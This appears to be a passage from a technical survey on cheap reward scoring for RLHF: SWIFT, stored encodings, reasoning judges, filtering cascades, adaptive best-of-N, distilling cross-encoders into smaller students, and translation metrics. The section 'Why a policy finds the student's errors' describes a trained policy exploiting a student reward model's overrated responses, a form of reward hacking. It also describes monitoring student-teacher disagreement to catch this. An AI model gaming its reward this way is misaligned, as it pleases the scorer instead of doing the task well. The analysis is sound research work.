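Guo and colleagues trained SWIFT on 6,000 questions per dataset, with eight responses per question, each labelled right or wrong. They compared it with six released reward models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, and with a version of one of these, Eurus-7B, that they fine-tuned on the same kind of data. The table shows best-of-N accuracy in percent, averaged over three policies and N = 4, 16 and 64.

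| Dataset | Best released reward model | Fine-tuned Eurus-7B | SWIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 52.9 | 51.1 | 57.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 85.4 | 88.4 | 89.0 |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra) | 70.2 | 67.9 | 72.8 |
| Code comprehension | 62.4 | 63.7 | 71.7 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 73.8 | 77.8 | 80.8 |

The fine-tuned model is the fairer comparison because SWIFT learned from the same policies and datasets used in the test. SWIFT scores 0.6 to 8 points higher than that model. All these tasks have right answers, so the results don't show whether the method would work as well for preferences about tone or helpfulness.

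SWIFT scores responses with very little computation, but best-of-N still has to generate all N of them. In the example with a 70B policy, eliminating the 8B reward model would remove about 10% of the operations. The developer may benefit more in practice from no longer having to keep a second large model in memory.

Guo and colleagues tested SWIFT only with fixed policies, and each policy needs its own version. In RLHF, every update changes the policy's hidden states, so a scorer trained on the old states could become unreliable. Developers could instead take the states from the frozen starting model, which often has to process every response anyway to compute the drift penalty. This would keep the scorer's inputs stable with little extra computation, but Guo and colleagues did not test it.

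### Stored encodings and fixed pools of responses

Researchers who study reward models often score the same responses repeatedly. *Reusing Embeddings* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proposes encoding each response once with a language model, storing the vector, and training only a small network on the stored vectors. The test set has 500 responses to each of 2,000 prompts, with every response stored as a vector of 2,048 numbers. At 16 bits per number, the million vectors take up about 4 gigabytes.

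Scoring the whole test set with a new small network usually takes less than a minute. Sun and colleagues estimate that a comparable best-of-500 evaluation with a 2B reward model requires 6 million model runs and over 100 GPU hours. In their measurements, training on 10,000 examples and evaluating on 4,000 took 28 seconds for a small neural network on an ordinary processor and 4,755 seconds for a fine-tuned 2B model on a GPU. The small network's speed let them repeat earlier research on averaging several reward models in 240 settings, five times each.

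The small networks matched the fine-tuned 2B model at judging harmlessness but did worse at judging helpfulness, where the larger model gained more from additional and cleaner labels. They were as good or better when labels were few or very noisy.

In *Diffusion Reward Models*, a small network draws many possible rewards from each stored encoding, so the large model that produced the encoding doesn't need to run again for each draw. The spread of these rewards reflects how much people might disagree.

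SWIFT and *Diffusion Reward Models* encode the prompt and response together. Sun and colleagues describe their stored vectors as by-products of generation, when the model has the prompt in its context, so these are joint encodings too. None of these methods supports the case for a bi-encoder that encodes prompt and response separately. They avoid computation by reusing a joint encoding, but a new response from the policy needs a new encoding, unless the policy's own states supply it.

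A bi-encoder could be useful when one text is a prompt-response pair and the other is a written criterion. Suppose a developer wants to score a fixed pool of 1 million prompt-response pairs under each of 1,000 criteria. A model that processes every combination from scratch needs a billion runs. A bi-encoder that encodes each prompt and its response together, and each criterion separately, needs 1,001,000. These numbers match the search example because each encoded pair is reused for all 1,000 criteria.

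Prompt caching also reduces the computation here. With 1,500 tokens per pair and 30 per criterion, a joint model that puts the criterion last can process each pair once and then only the 30 tokens of each criterion. This reduces the total from 1.5 trillion tokens to 32 billion, compared with 1.5 billion for the bi-encoder. If the developer knows all the criteria in advance, the model can score each response on every criterion and then discard the stored states for that response. If new criteria may be added later, storing the states for the whole pool would take about 220 terabytes for the 8B Qwen3 model, whereas the bi-encoder's vectors of 4,096 numbers would take about 8 gigabytes.

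### Judges that write out their reasoning

Some reward models write an analysis of the response before they score it. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards* that scoring then becomes a full text-generation task that competes with the policy for GPUs. In one of their tests, the policy had 7 billion parameters and the reward model had 30 billion, of which about 3 billion were active for each token. Their system moves GPUs between generation, scoring and training as the workload changes. It processed 1.5 to 2.05 times as many tokens per second as systems that either run the three tasks in turn on all GPUs or give each task a fixed set of GPUs.

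In the earlier example, suppose a 70B judge writes 1,000 tokens about each of the 64 responses. Processing the prompt and responses takes 9.0 × 10¹⁵ operations, and writing the analyses takes another 9.0 × 10¹⁵. Scoring now takes twice as many operations as generation, and half of them are spent writing one token at a time, which is slow. Scoring each criterion separately multiplies the computation again.

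In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how much computation a smaller judge saves in a complete training run. Both judges processed the question, the response and one criterion together, and each question had about 7.5 criteria on average. One judge was an 8B model that generated a verdict. The other was a frozen 1.7B model with a linear classifier on its final state, trained on 500 responses labelled by GPT-4o.

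| Judge | Total judging time | Length of training run | Policy's final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, generates a verdict | 24.98 hours | 11 h 12 min | 0.594 |
| 1.7B, linear classifier | 2.33 hours | 8 h 52 min | 0.643 |

The large judge used 10.7 times as much judging time, but its training run was only 1.26 times as long, because many judging calls ran in parallel and the other stages took the same time. Each hour of judging added about six minutes to the run. At that rate, a judge that took no time would shorten the faster run by another 14 minutes, or less than 3%.

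Model size alone could account for a factor of almost five in judging time, so this experiment doesn't isolate the time spent generating a verdict. The policy scores are also biased towards the small judge, because GPT-4o both supplied its training labels and graded the final policies. The comparison still shows that a joint scorer can take little compute. Scheduling can also keep much of the judging time from adding to training time. *RRC* (2026) reports almost the same training time as its baseline when several copies of a generative judge run in parallel and their work overlaps with policy updates.

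### Filtering before expensive scoring

When an expensive judge accounts for most of the cost, it makes sense to copy the two stages of a search engine. A cheap scorer can rank all the responses and pass only the best ones to the judge. In the running example, this gives:

| Procedure | Operations |
|---|---|
| Generate 64 responses | 9.0 × 10¹⁵ |
| 70B reasoning judge scores all 64 | 18.0 × 10¹⁵ |
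| 8B reward model scores all 64, then the judge scores the top 8 | 3.3 × 10¹⁵ |

The filter reduces the compute used for scoring by about 80% and total compute, including generation, by more than half. Instead of a bi-encoder, the filter could be a joint reward model with prompt caching, which uses the same amount of compute, or a scorer like SWIFT, which uses almost none. As in search, the second stage can't recover a good response that the first stage has discarded.

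Filtering suits best-of-N better than policy training, because best-of-N needs only one winner, while training methods that compare each reward with the group's average need a score for every response. With those methods, a developer would have to leave the discarded responses out of the update or use the filtering model's scores for them, which may be on a different scale from the main reward model's. There seem to be no published measurements of such a cascade on language model responses.

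Evidence from search on small scorers doesn't carry over directly to RLHF. Petrov and colleagues gave cross-encoders 25 milliseconds per query to rerank BM25's results. A model with 4 million parameters reached an nDCG@10 of 0.652, while one with 335 million reached 0.431, because the small model had time to score many more documents. Those additional documents already exist in search, but in the RLHF example the policy would have to write each additional response, which takes 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations. Replacing the 8B reward model with a 1B model saves a tenth of that per response, so it would take the savings from ten responses to generate one more.

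### Generating fewer responses

Generation takes more computation than ordinary scoring, so a developer can usually save more by using the scores to decide when to stop generating than by scoring more efficiently. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) proposes generating a first batch of responses, scoring them, and generating a second batch only if the expected improvement justifies it.

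Reward scores are not comparable across prompts, so Jacobson and colleagues convert each score to the share of the policy's possible responses to that prompt that would score lower. Call this share u for the best response in the first batch. For a new response, the share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The probability that at least one of n new responses exceeds a value m is therefore 1 − mⁿ. Adding up this probability over all values of m from u to 1 gives the expected improvement:

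(1 − u) − (1 − uⁿ⁺¹) / (n + 1).

If the best response so far beats 90% of the policy's responses, eight more will raise this figure by 3.2 percentage points on average. If it already beats 99%, they will raise it by only 0.04 points on average. The system weighs the expected improvement against the additional computation and delay. It predicts the delay from the time the first batch took, so it is less likely to generate a second batch after a slow first one.

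In practice, the true distribution of scores is unknown, so the system estimates u from the first batch, using a model fitted to other prompts. In simulations on a preference benchmark, the method achieved the same reward as ordinary best-of-N with a lower combined total of generations and delay. Accounting for the measured delay saved at least as much as a fixed stopping rule, and more when delays varied widely. The simulations gave the system the exact expected delay of the second batch, which a real server could only estimate.

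Jacobson and colleagues also describe an earlier method, Speculative Rejection, that scores unfinished responses and abandons the weakest. In the example with 64 responses, abandoning half after 250 tokens would save 3.4 × 10¹⁵ operations in generation, more than three times the number needed to score all 64 with the 8B reward model. The method may abandon a response that starts weakly but would have ended well, and a reward model trained only on complete responses may judge openings poorly.

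## Training a cheap scorer to imitate an expensive one

Developers can make a fast scorer more accurate by training it on the scores of a slower one. Researchers call this *distillation*, with the slow model as the *teacher* and the fast one as the *student*. In search, the teacher is usually a cross-encoder and the student a bi-encoder, and distillation recovers part of the accuracy lost by encoding the query and document separately. A distilled reward model would normally still be a cross-encoder, but it would be smaller than its teacher or give a score without writing out its reasoning. The student's errors matter more in RLHF than in search, because the policy learns to write whatever the student scores highly, including responses that the teacher would score poorly.

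### From teacher scores to a training loss

A developer first picks candidate passages for each training query, usually from the top results of an existing search engine. The teacher scores each candidate, and the developer trains the student to reproduce those scores. Ordinary training on MS MARCO treats one passage as right and the others as wrong, although many of the others also answer the query. A teacher can instead give two good passages almost equal scores.

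The simplest loss is the squared difference between the two models' scores, which *Distilling Knowledge from Reader to Retriever for Question Answering* (2020) lists as one option. Different kinds of model produce scores in different ranges, however, so *Improving Efficient Neural Ranking Models with Cross-Architecture Knowledge Distillation* (2020) compares only score differences. Write t for the teacher's scores and s for the student's, with t⁺ and s⁺ for the passage labelled as right. The *Margin-MSE* loss is

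L = Σⱼ [(s⁺ − sⱼ) − (t⁺ − tⱼ)]²,

where j runs over the other candidates. If the teacher prefers one of them to the labelled passage, its margin is negative and the student learns to reverse the label.

*Listwise distillation* turns the scores of all the candidates into shares that add up to 1:

pᵢ = e^(tᵢ/T) / Σₖ e^(tₖ/T).

The student's shares uᵢ are computed from its own scores in the same way. The loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/uᵢ). The temperature T controls how evenly the shares are spread.

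The third loss is the multi-margin loss of Menon and colleagues, which extends Margin-MSE and pays special attention to the wrong passage with the highest score. The student has to match the teacher's score for the right passage and keep every wrong passage at or below the teacher's highest score for a wrong one, t*. For one right passage, a loss that does this is

L = (s⁺ − t⁺)² + Σⱼ max(0, sⱼ − t*)².

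When this loss reaches zero, the student's margin is at least as large as the teacher's.

Suppose the query is again about the bad guy in *The Lord of the Rings*, and the student wrongly gives a passage about the hero the higher score.

| Passage | Teacher's score | Student's score | Teacher's share, T = 1 | Student's share, T = 1 | Teacher's share, T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron (right) | 5 | 3 | 0.876 | 0.268 | 0.53 |
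| The hero | 3 | 4 | 0.119 | 0.727 | 0.32 |
| The film's budget | 0 | −1 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.15 |

The teacher's margins are 2 and 5 and the student's are −1 and 4, so the Margin-MSE loss is 3² + 1² = 10. The listwise loss at T = 1 is 0.82. Its slope with respect to each student score is uᵢ − pᵢ, so training raises the Sauron passage's score and lowers the hero passage's score equally strongly (0.61), but hardly changes the budget passage's score. At a higher temperature, the budget passage has more influence. The multi-margin loss is 2² + 1² + 0 = 5, and the budget passage adds nothing to it because its score is already below 3.

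Adding a constant to all of the student's scores for a query changes neither the Margin-MSE loss nor the listwise loss. The Bradley-Terry loss has the same property, so the scores of a reward model trained with it have an arbitrary level on each prompt. Margin-MSE and the listwise loss suit such a teacher because the student doesn't have to learn that level, as it would if it were trained to copy the raw scores.

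### Copying the teacher's vectors

If the teacher is a large bi-encoder, the student can copy its vectors as well as its scores. Kim, Rawat and colleagues (2023), in *EmbedDistill*, add the distance between the teacher's and the student's vectors to the loss. Let f and g be the teacher's vectors for a query and a document, and f′ and g′ the student's. Then

f · g − f′ · g′ = (f − f′) · g + f′ · (g − g′).

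If no vector is longer than K, the student's and teacher's scores differ by at most K times the sum of two distances: the distance between their query vectors and the distance between their document vectors. So if the student's vectors are close to the teacher's, its scores must be too, even for a query and document that never appeared together in training.

Kim and colleagues also reuse the teacher's document encoder unchanged in the student and train only a small query encoder, which removes the second term. This suits a search engine, which can run the large document encoder in advance. In RLHF, the responses are new and contain nearly all the tokens, so a student with the large response encoder would save almost no computation.

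A cross-encoder produces one vector for the query and document together, so it has no separate vectors for a student to copy. Training pushes this joint vector towards the final layer's weights for relevant pairs and away from them for irrelevant ones, so the vector contains little information beyond the score. Kim and colleagues found that copying it often made the student overfit severely. They changed the teacher's last step so that the joint run produces two vectors, one for the query and one for the document. A standard reward model also applies a linear layer to a single joint vector, so copying that vector would probably cause the same problem.

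In *USTAD*, the same group (Kim, Rawat and colleagues, 2024) later trained a single transformer that works as a cross-encoder when it receives the two texts together and as a bi-encoder when it receives them separately. According to Menon, the USTAD teacher reaches an MRR@10 of 40.0 on MS MARCO. Kim and colleagues report that students with a tenth as many trainable parameters keep 95% to 97% of the teacher's performance, which would be 38.0 to 38.8 on this measure. The loss of up to two points is larger than it sounds, because the whole gap between bi-encoder and cross-encoder was four points in the LITE experiments on the same benchmark.

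### Going through late interaction

Training a bi-encoder to imitate a cross-encoder may be hard because the two work so differently. ColBERT, which encodes the texts separately and then compares their token vectors, could serve as an intermediate step. Lin, Yang and Lin (2021) point out that it also takes less compute to use as a teacher. For a batch of 100 queries and 100 passages, ColBERT encodes 200 texts and can then compare all 10,000 pairs, while a cross-encoder has to run once for each pair.

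*ERNIE-Search* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) trains a cross-encoder, ColBERT and a bi-encoder together. ColBERT learns from the cross-encoder's scores and from its attention between query and passage tokens. The bi-encoder shares ColBERT's encoders and learns from both ColBERT and the cross-encoder. On MS MARCO, the bi-encoder's MRR@10 was 38.6 before this joint training and 40.1 after it. With direct distillation from the cross-encoder alone, it reached 39.9, so the route through ColBERT added only 0.2 points. Without the direct route, it reached 39.6. A good cross-encoder teacher apparently matters much more than the intermediate step.

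### How much of the gap closes

Menon and colleagues proposed their loss to reduce overfitting in bi-encoders. They report that other ways of limiting overfitting were not enough, while distillation improved the bi-encoders on MS MARCO and Natural Questions. With a six-layer BERT, distillation nearly closed the gap with the cross-encoder on ordinary test queries, but a clear gap remained on the TREC queries, a small set with many labelled passages per query. The distilled model's margins were only slightly better than those of an ordinary bi-encoder. The LITE experiments also give reason for caution, because the bi-encoder that trailed by four points there had learned from a cross-encoder's scores too.

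Tamber, Kazi and colleagues (2025), in *Conventional Contrastive Learning Often Falls Short*, applied listwise distillation to already strong bi-encoders. A language model wrote synthetic queries for passages from each target collection. The bi-encoder retrieved 20 passages per query, and RankT5, a cross-encoder with 3 billion parameters, scored them. The researchers then compared further training with only a contrastive loss, which raises the passage the query was written for above the others, to training that combined this loss with distillation. The table shows the average nDCG@10 over two sets of TREC queries and four BEIR datasets.

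| Bi-encoder | Before further training | Contrastive loss only | With distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE | 61.3 | 60.2 | 63.8 |
| GTE | 63.0 | 61.5 | 64.4 |
| Arctic | 63.0 | 61.2 | 64.2 |
| E5, without supervised training | 53.4 | 60.0 | 64.5 |

Contrastive training made the three finished models worse, even though the researchers used the teacher's scores to remove passages that were labeled wrong but were probably right. Distillation must therefore help in some way beyond avoiding bad labels.

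Tamber and colleagues found that synthetic queries worked about as well as human ones. They generated six kinds, including questions, claims, titles and keywords. The full mixture gave the best results on most test sets, but most of its advantage came from having more queries. When they cut it to the size of a single kind, it did no better than ordinary user queries.

The teacher's quality limits how much the student can gain. On the eight datasets where RankT5, the teacher, ranked better than BGE, the student, distillation closed between 21% and 74% of the gap, and about half on average. On the other four, RankT5 ranked worse than BGE, and distillation lowered BGE's score. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, BGE scored 86.3 before distillation and 80.0 after, while RankT5 scored 84.9. In a separate experiment, Tamber and colleagues added a second teacher with broader training, and the student's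 score on FEVER rose from 76.7 to 87.8.

RankT5 is about 27 times the size of BGE, so these figures reflect differences in both size and design. In *The Case Against Generation for Retrieval*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) built both teacher and student from the same 0.6B version of Qwen3. Their models recommend products, with the user's history as the query and the product description as the document.

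| Products | Recall@10 without distillation | With distillation | Cross-encoder | Recall gap closed | nDCG@10 gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 7.2% | 8.3% | 9.6% | 45% | 27% |
| Sports | 4.2% | 5.4% | 6.8% | 48% | 34% |
| Toys | 9.9% | 10.8% | 12.2% | 37% | 2% |

Distillation closed less of the gap on nDCG@10, which gives more credit the nearer the right product is to the top. For toys, nDCG over the top five results fell slightly. The student improved more at getting the right product into the top ten than at putting it first, and best-of-N needs the best output ranked first.

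### Which candidates the teacher should score

Hard negatives are valuable in contrastive training, and search developers have built elaborate systems to find them, including an ensemble of twelve models for one popular dataset. Parry, Ganguly and MacAvaney (2025), in *Disentangling Locality and Entropy in Ranking Distillation*, tested whether such effort helps when a teacher scores the candidates. They trained bi-encoders on 16 passages per query from four sources, using listwise distillation and RankNet, an older loss that uses only the teacher's order, and compared these with a contrastive loss. The table shows nDCG@10.

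| Source of candidates | TREC 2019: contrastive | TREC 2019: listwise | TREC 2019: RankNet | BEIR: contrastive | BEIR: listwise | BEIR: RankNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 54.6 | 57.1 | 33.6 | 45.9 | 44.7 | 32.3 |
| BM25 | 64.2 | 65.5 | 65.3 | 46.2 | 46.6 | 46.8 |
| Teacher's own ranking | 63.4 | 66.0 | 65.7 | 45.6 | 46.7 | 47.5 |
| Twelve-model ensemble | 65.8 | 66.0 | 67.9 | 45.9 | 48.5 | 49.4 |

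With distillation, most of the gain comes from replacing random passages with BM25's results. The ensemble improves bi-encoders by up to about 2.6 more points, but it lowered the BEIR scores of some distilled cross-encoders, and Parry and colleagues found no consistent benefit that would justify the extra computation. RankNet did very badly on random passages, probably because it gives every pair equal weight and the order of two irrelevant passages is mostly noise.

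They also selected training queries by how uncertain the teacher's ranking of the candidates was. For a cross-encoder trained with the contrastive loss, keeping the queries with medium uncertainty raised the TREC 2019 score from 68.1 to 72.3 but lowered the BEIR score from 47.2 to 46.5. Selecting queries this way can evidently fit a model more closely to one kind of data while making it worse on others.

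### Large language models as teachers

A cross-encoder can also be the student. In *Rank-DistiLLM*, Schlatt, Fröbe and colleagues (2024) used RankZephyr, a large language model that reads a list of passages and writes out their order, to rerank the top results for 10,000 MS MARCO queries. They then used these lists to train cross-encoders built on the small language model ELECTRA. The students were up to 173 times faster than the large language models and used up to 24 times less memory.

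On the TREC 2019 queries, with BM25's top 100 passages as candidates, ELECTRA scored 68.7 after training on human labels alone and 72.0 after further training on RankZephyr's lists. RankZephyr itself scored 71.9, and a larger ELECTRA scored 73.3. The gain over human labels alone was not statistically significant, so the experiment is stronger evidence that a small cross-encoder can match a large language model than that it needs to be trained on one's rankings. Lists of 50 passages worked best, and lists of 100 were slightly worse.

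Morand and colleagues compared this method with others in their 162 training runs, using the same lists from RankZephyr. The two best losses overall were a contrastive loss on human labels and Margin-MSE with scores from three cross-encoders. The two losses based on RankZephyr's order did worse than both overall. They did well on the TREC 2019 queries with ELECTRA (77.0 against 75.2 for the contrastive loss) but poorly with very small students. A 17-million-parameter model averaged 32.5 on BEIR with the better of these two losses and 43.7 with Margin-MSE. Language models are not always better teachers than cross-encoders, especially when they supply an order without scores.

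The choice of candidates mattered here too. The contrastive loss performed best with wrong passages sampled from ColBERT's top 500, but with wrong passages from the top 50, it fell below every other method in the comparison, including the losses that learned from the teacher's order. Morand and colleagues attribute this to correct but unlabelled passages near the top. Reward models constantly have to score similar candidates, because many of a policy's responses to a prompt are about equally good. Labelling one as the winner and the rest as wrong would exaggerate small differences, so graded teacher scores may be even more useful for reward models than for search.

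### Distilling a judge into a reward model

Training a reward model as a student takes few changes. A larger reward model, or a language model acting as a judge, compares pairs of responses in place of human annotators. The student then learns these preferences with the Bradley-Terry loss, which for a single pair is the same as the RankNet loss.

If the teacher supplies scores, the student can also learn how strong each preference is. Let Δ be the difference between the student's scores for two responses, and p the teacher's probability that the first is better, which is σ of the teacher's score difference. The loss is

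L = −p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ).

Apart from a constant, this loss is listwise distillation with two candidates and T = 1, and it is lowest when Δ equals the teacher's score difference. Suppose the teacher scores two summaries of a rental contract 5.2 and 5.0. Then p is 0.55, and the student is trained to give them nearly equal scores. If the label recorded only which summary won, the loss would keep falling as the student scored the winner further above the other.

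A judge that answers in words can still provide such scores. The teacher model used by Xu and colleagues, like the Qwen3 reranker, gets its score by comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word. A developer could ask a judge whether a response meets a criterion and compute a score in the same way.

The 1.7B judge of Xie and colleagues was distilled from GPT-4o in this way. The policy trained against it outscored the one trained against the 8B judge, which is encouraging because it measures the finished policy and not only the student's agreement with its teacher. But GPT-4o also graded the policies, and the experiment didn't include a policy trained directly on GPT-4o's scores, so it can't show how much quality a developer loses by replacing the teacher with the student. A direct test would train one policy on each model's scores and have people, or an unrelated judge, compare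 the results.

### Why a policy finds the student's errors

A search student usually scores documents like those it trained on, so close agreement with its teacher on held-out queries is reasonable evidence that it will work in practice. *Rank-DistiLLM* shows what can happen when the candidates come from a different source. Schlatt and colleagues trained some students on passages from BM25 and others on passages from ColBERT, a stronger first stage, then tested every student on both kinds of passages. The table shows nDCG@10 on the TREC 2019 queries. All the models had first trained on human labels.

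| Further training | Reranking BM25's results | Reranking ColBERT's results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7 | 73.9 |
| GPT-3.5's order of BM25's top 20 | 66.4 | 47.7 |
| RankZephyr's order of BM25's results | 67.2 | 71.4 |
| RankZephyr's order of ColBERT's results | 72.0 | 76.8 |

ColBERT's own ranking scores 73.2. Both students trained on BM25's results lowered that score when they reranked ColBERT's candidates, one of them drastically. These candidates were better than BM25's, but they differed from the ones on which each student had learned to imitate its teacher. A policy that improves during RLHF similarly changes the candidates that the reward model scores.

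RLHF makes the change more harmful because the student's scores determine its direction. If τ is again the weight of the penalty for drift and s is the student's score for a response, then under the policy that maximizes the training objective, the response's probability is its original probability times e^(s/τ), rescaled so the probabilities add up to 1. Responses that the student overrates therefore become more common.

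Suppose 1% of the starting policy's contract summaries quote clause numbers, and the student overrates these by 3 points. The student agrees with the teacher about everything else, and the summaries are otherwise equally good. The student's average error on the starting policy's outputs is only 0.03 points, so it looks almost perfect. Training with τ = 0.5 multiplies the odds of a summary with clause numbers by e⁶, or about 400. These summaries then make up 80% of the outputs, which raises the student's average error to 2.4 points even though the student hasn't changed. Underrating does less visible damage, because the policy stops writing the responses that the student underrates.

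Best-of-N has a milder version of this problem. With 16 summaries per prompt, there is a 15% chance that at least one quotes clause numbers and is selected. But best-of-N can make a response at most N times as likely as before, whereas policy training has no such limit.

A theorem by Parry and colleagues bounds the student's error under such a shift, using the largest factor by which any candidate is more common in use than in the training pool. To keep the part of the bound that depends on sample size unchanged, the amount of training data has to grow in proportion to this factor, which could mean up to 64 times as much data for best-of-64. Parry and colleagues' estimates of the factor for search datasets are very uncertain, so the theorem is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

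### Choosing hard negatives from the current policy

The clause-number error is hard to find in the starting policy's summaries because only one in a hundred contains it, but most of the trained policy's summaries contain it. A developer who refreshes the student should therefore have the teacher score responses from the current policy. The most useful hard negatives are responses that the student scores highly and the teacher doesn't. The developer can find them by sampling several responses per prompt and having the teacher score the ones the student scores highest.

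The sample should also include some random responses. If the student trains only on the responses it scores highest, it may become less accurate on ordinary ones, which the policy may produce again after the refresh. A few examples from earlier rounds would help for the same reason. Parry and colleagues found that ordinary BM25 candidates were nearly as good as those from a compute-intensive ensemble, which suggests that selection can be simple as long as the responses come from the current policy.

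Refreshing does not have to remove every error. If the student's error on clause numbers shrinks from 3 points to 0.5, training multiplies their odds by only e¹, and their share rises from 1% to less than 3%. An error matters when it is large compared with τ, so a weaker penalty for drift needs a more accurate student or more frequent refreshes.

Regularly scoring a sample of the policy's outputs with both student and teacher can show when a refresh is due. If the student's average score keeps rising while the teacher's stays level or falls, the policy is exploiting the difference between them. Agreement on the original held-out comparisons would not reveal this. In the earlier example with a 70B judge that writes out its reasoning, having the judge score 8 of the 64 responses on one prompt in ten would add about 2.5% to the cost of generation, far less than new human comparisons would cost.

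The teacher can also remain part of the scoring. In best-of-N, the student can filter the samples so that the teacher scores only those that remain, and the teacher can still reject a summary that the student overrated. Training the policy on the student's scores alone lacks this check between refreshes. Even frequent refreshes correct only the student's departures from its teacher, so the policy can still overoptimize by exploiting the teacher's own mistakes.

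## Separate and joint scorers of translations, summaries and images

Researchers in fields close to RLHF have scored generated outputs with both separate and joint designs. The best evidence comes from translation. In the comparison between the most similar translation scorers, encoding all the texts together was not by itself more accurate than encoding them separately, probably because both scorers also received a correct translation. Comparisons of summary and image scorers are less conclusive because the scorers differ in too many other ways. Separate encoding has clear advantages when a system compares many outputs with one another or scores one response for many users.

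### How COMET compares separate vectors

A translation *metric* estimates how good people would find a translation. The source text corresponds to the prompt and the translation to the response. Many metrics also receive a *reference*, a professional translation, which has no counterpart in an ordinary reward model.

Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, run the multilingual language model XLM-RoBERTa (XLM-R) separately on the source, the translation and the reference. For each token, COMET takes a weighted average of the vectors from all layers, and it then averages over the tokens. This gives one vector per text: s for the source, h for the translation and r for the reference. A small neural network receives the combined list

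[h; r; h ⊙ s; h ⊙ r; |h − s|; |h − r|],

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and |·| takes the size of each difference. The network outputs a score, and training minimizes its squared distance from the human rating. A dot product would simply add up the entries of h ⊙ s, whereas this network can weight and combine them in more complicated ways. The vectors still have to contain everything the network needs.

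A second version of COMET computes its score from distances instead of using such a network. Rei and colleagues trained it on pairs of translations so that the better one lies closer to both the source and the reference. The score is 1/(1 + d), where d is the harmonic mean of the translation's distances from the two texts. If those distances are 1 and 3, d is 1.5 and the score is 0.4.

Rei and colleagues tested the metrics on pairs of translations from WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, in which people had rated one translation higher. *Kendall's tau* is the share of pairs that a metric orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly. The table shows tau multiplied by 100 and averaged over translations from English into eight languages.

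| Metric | Human ratings used in training | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU (shared words) | None | 36 |
| BERTScore with XLM-R | None | 50 |
| COMET with network | 173,000 translations, by editing needed | 50 |
| COMET with network | 12,000 translations, by errors | 52 |
| COMET with distances | WMT comparisons from 2017 and 2018 | 59 |

BERTScore is a late-interaction metric that compares the translation with the reference. The simplest version of COMET did best, but it had been trained on the same kind of comparisons that the test used. The table is therefore better evidence about the effect of training data than about how a metric should combine its vectors.

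### UniTE reads the texts together

*UniTE* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2022) joins the translation, source and reference into one input for XLM-R. A small network turns the first token's final vector into a score. The paper compares this model with COMET and with a plain joint model with no special changes to its attention or training. All build on XLM-R and learn from WMT ratings. The table again shows Kendall's tau times 100.

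| Scorer | Encoding | Into English | Other directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | Separate | 33.6 | 52.7 |
| Plain joint model | Joint | 33.4 | 51.7 |
| UniTE, some attention blocked | Joint | 34.8 | – |
| UniTE, extra pretraining into English | Joint | 35.0 | 53.1 |
| UniTE, extra pretraining in both directions | Joint | 34.2 | 54.3 |

The plain joint model did slightly worse than COMET. For translations into English, it did better when given only the translation and reference, scoring 33.9. Wan and colleagues suspect that adding the source as a third text hurt its performance, because XLM-R's pretraining involved at most two texts at a time.

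Two changes improved joint encoding. The first was to block some of the attention. With full attention, UniTE scored 34.1 on translation into English. The score rose to 34.8 when source tokens could not attend to the translation, and to 34.6 when translation tokens could not attend to the source. It fell to 33.6 when translation tokens could not attend to the reference, the largest loss from any restriction. Prompt tokens in a decoder reward model cannot attend to the response either, so the 34.8 result is further evidence that this restriction loses little. In UniTE, however, information can still pass from the translation to the source through the reference.

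The second change was more training. Wan and colleagues pretrained UniTE on machine translations, some deliberately damaged, that earlier versions of UniTE had labelled. They also trained one model to score translations given the source, the reference, or both. Without this mixture of inputs in the final training stage, UniTE's score on translations into English fell from 35.0 to 33.9, close to COMET's. UniTE's lead over COMET therefore comes from training and attention patterns as well as joint encoding, and we can't tell from this experiment how much COMET would gain from similar pretraining.

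Search researchers usually found a larger advantage for cross-encoders. The reference translation probably explains much of the difference. With a reference, the metric mainly compares the meanings of two sentences in the same language, which pretrained vectors represent fairly well. A reward model has only the prompt, and a good response may look nothing like it. The most relevant translation test would therefore leave out the reference. Without it, the plain joint model scored 27.7 and UniTE 30.0, but Wan and colleagues did not include a version of COMET trained to score without a reference.

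### Agreement with human ratings in 2025 and 2026

In WMT's yearly shared task, researchers submit metrics and the organizers compare them with human ratings. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 14 language pairs with reference translations. *System-level* agreement measures whether a metric ranks whole translation systems as people do, accounting for how certain each difference is. *Segment-level* agreement is the share of pairs of translations of the same text that the metric orders correctly, including ties. Segment-level agreement matters more for a reward model, because best-of-N and policy training compare responses to the same prompt.

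| Metric | Encoding | Language model | Reference | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | Separate | XLM-R | Yes | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| COMETKiwi | Joint | InfoXLM | No | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| MetricX-25-Ref | Joint | Gemma 3 12B | Yes | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| MetricX-25-QE | Joint | Gemma 3 12B | No | 0.681 | 0.524 |
| YiSi-1 | Late interaction | XLM-R or BERT | Yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |
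| chrF | Shared character sequences | None | Yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | Joint | GPT-4.1 | No | 0.849 | 0.489 |

COMET-22, a 2022 version of COMET, matched MetricX-25-Ref at the segment level despite using a much smaller and older language model. This is weaker evidence for separate encoding than it appears, because chrF, which has no neural network, beat both of them. Lavie and colleagues call the strength of such simple metrics surprising and suggest as possible causes that the source texts were longer and deliberately difficult, and that the task covered more languages than before. Training on ratings from earlier years may have prepared the trained metrics poorly for these conditions.

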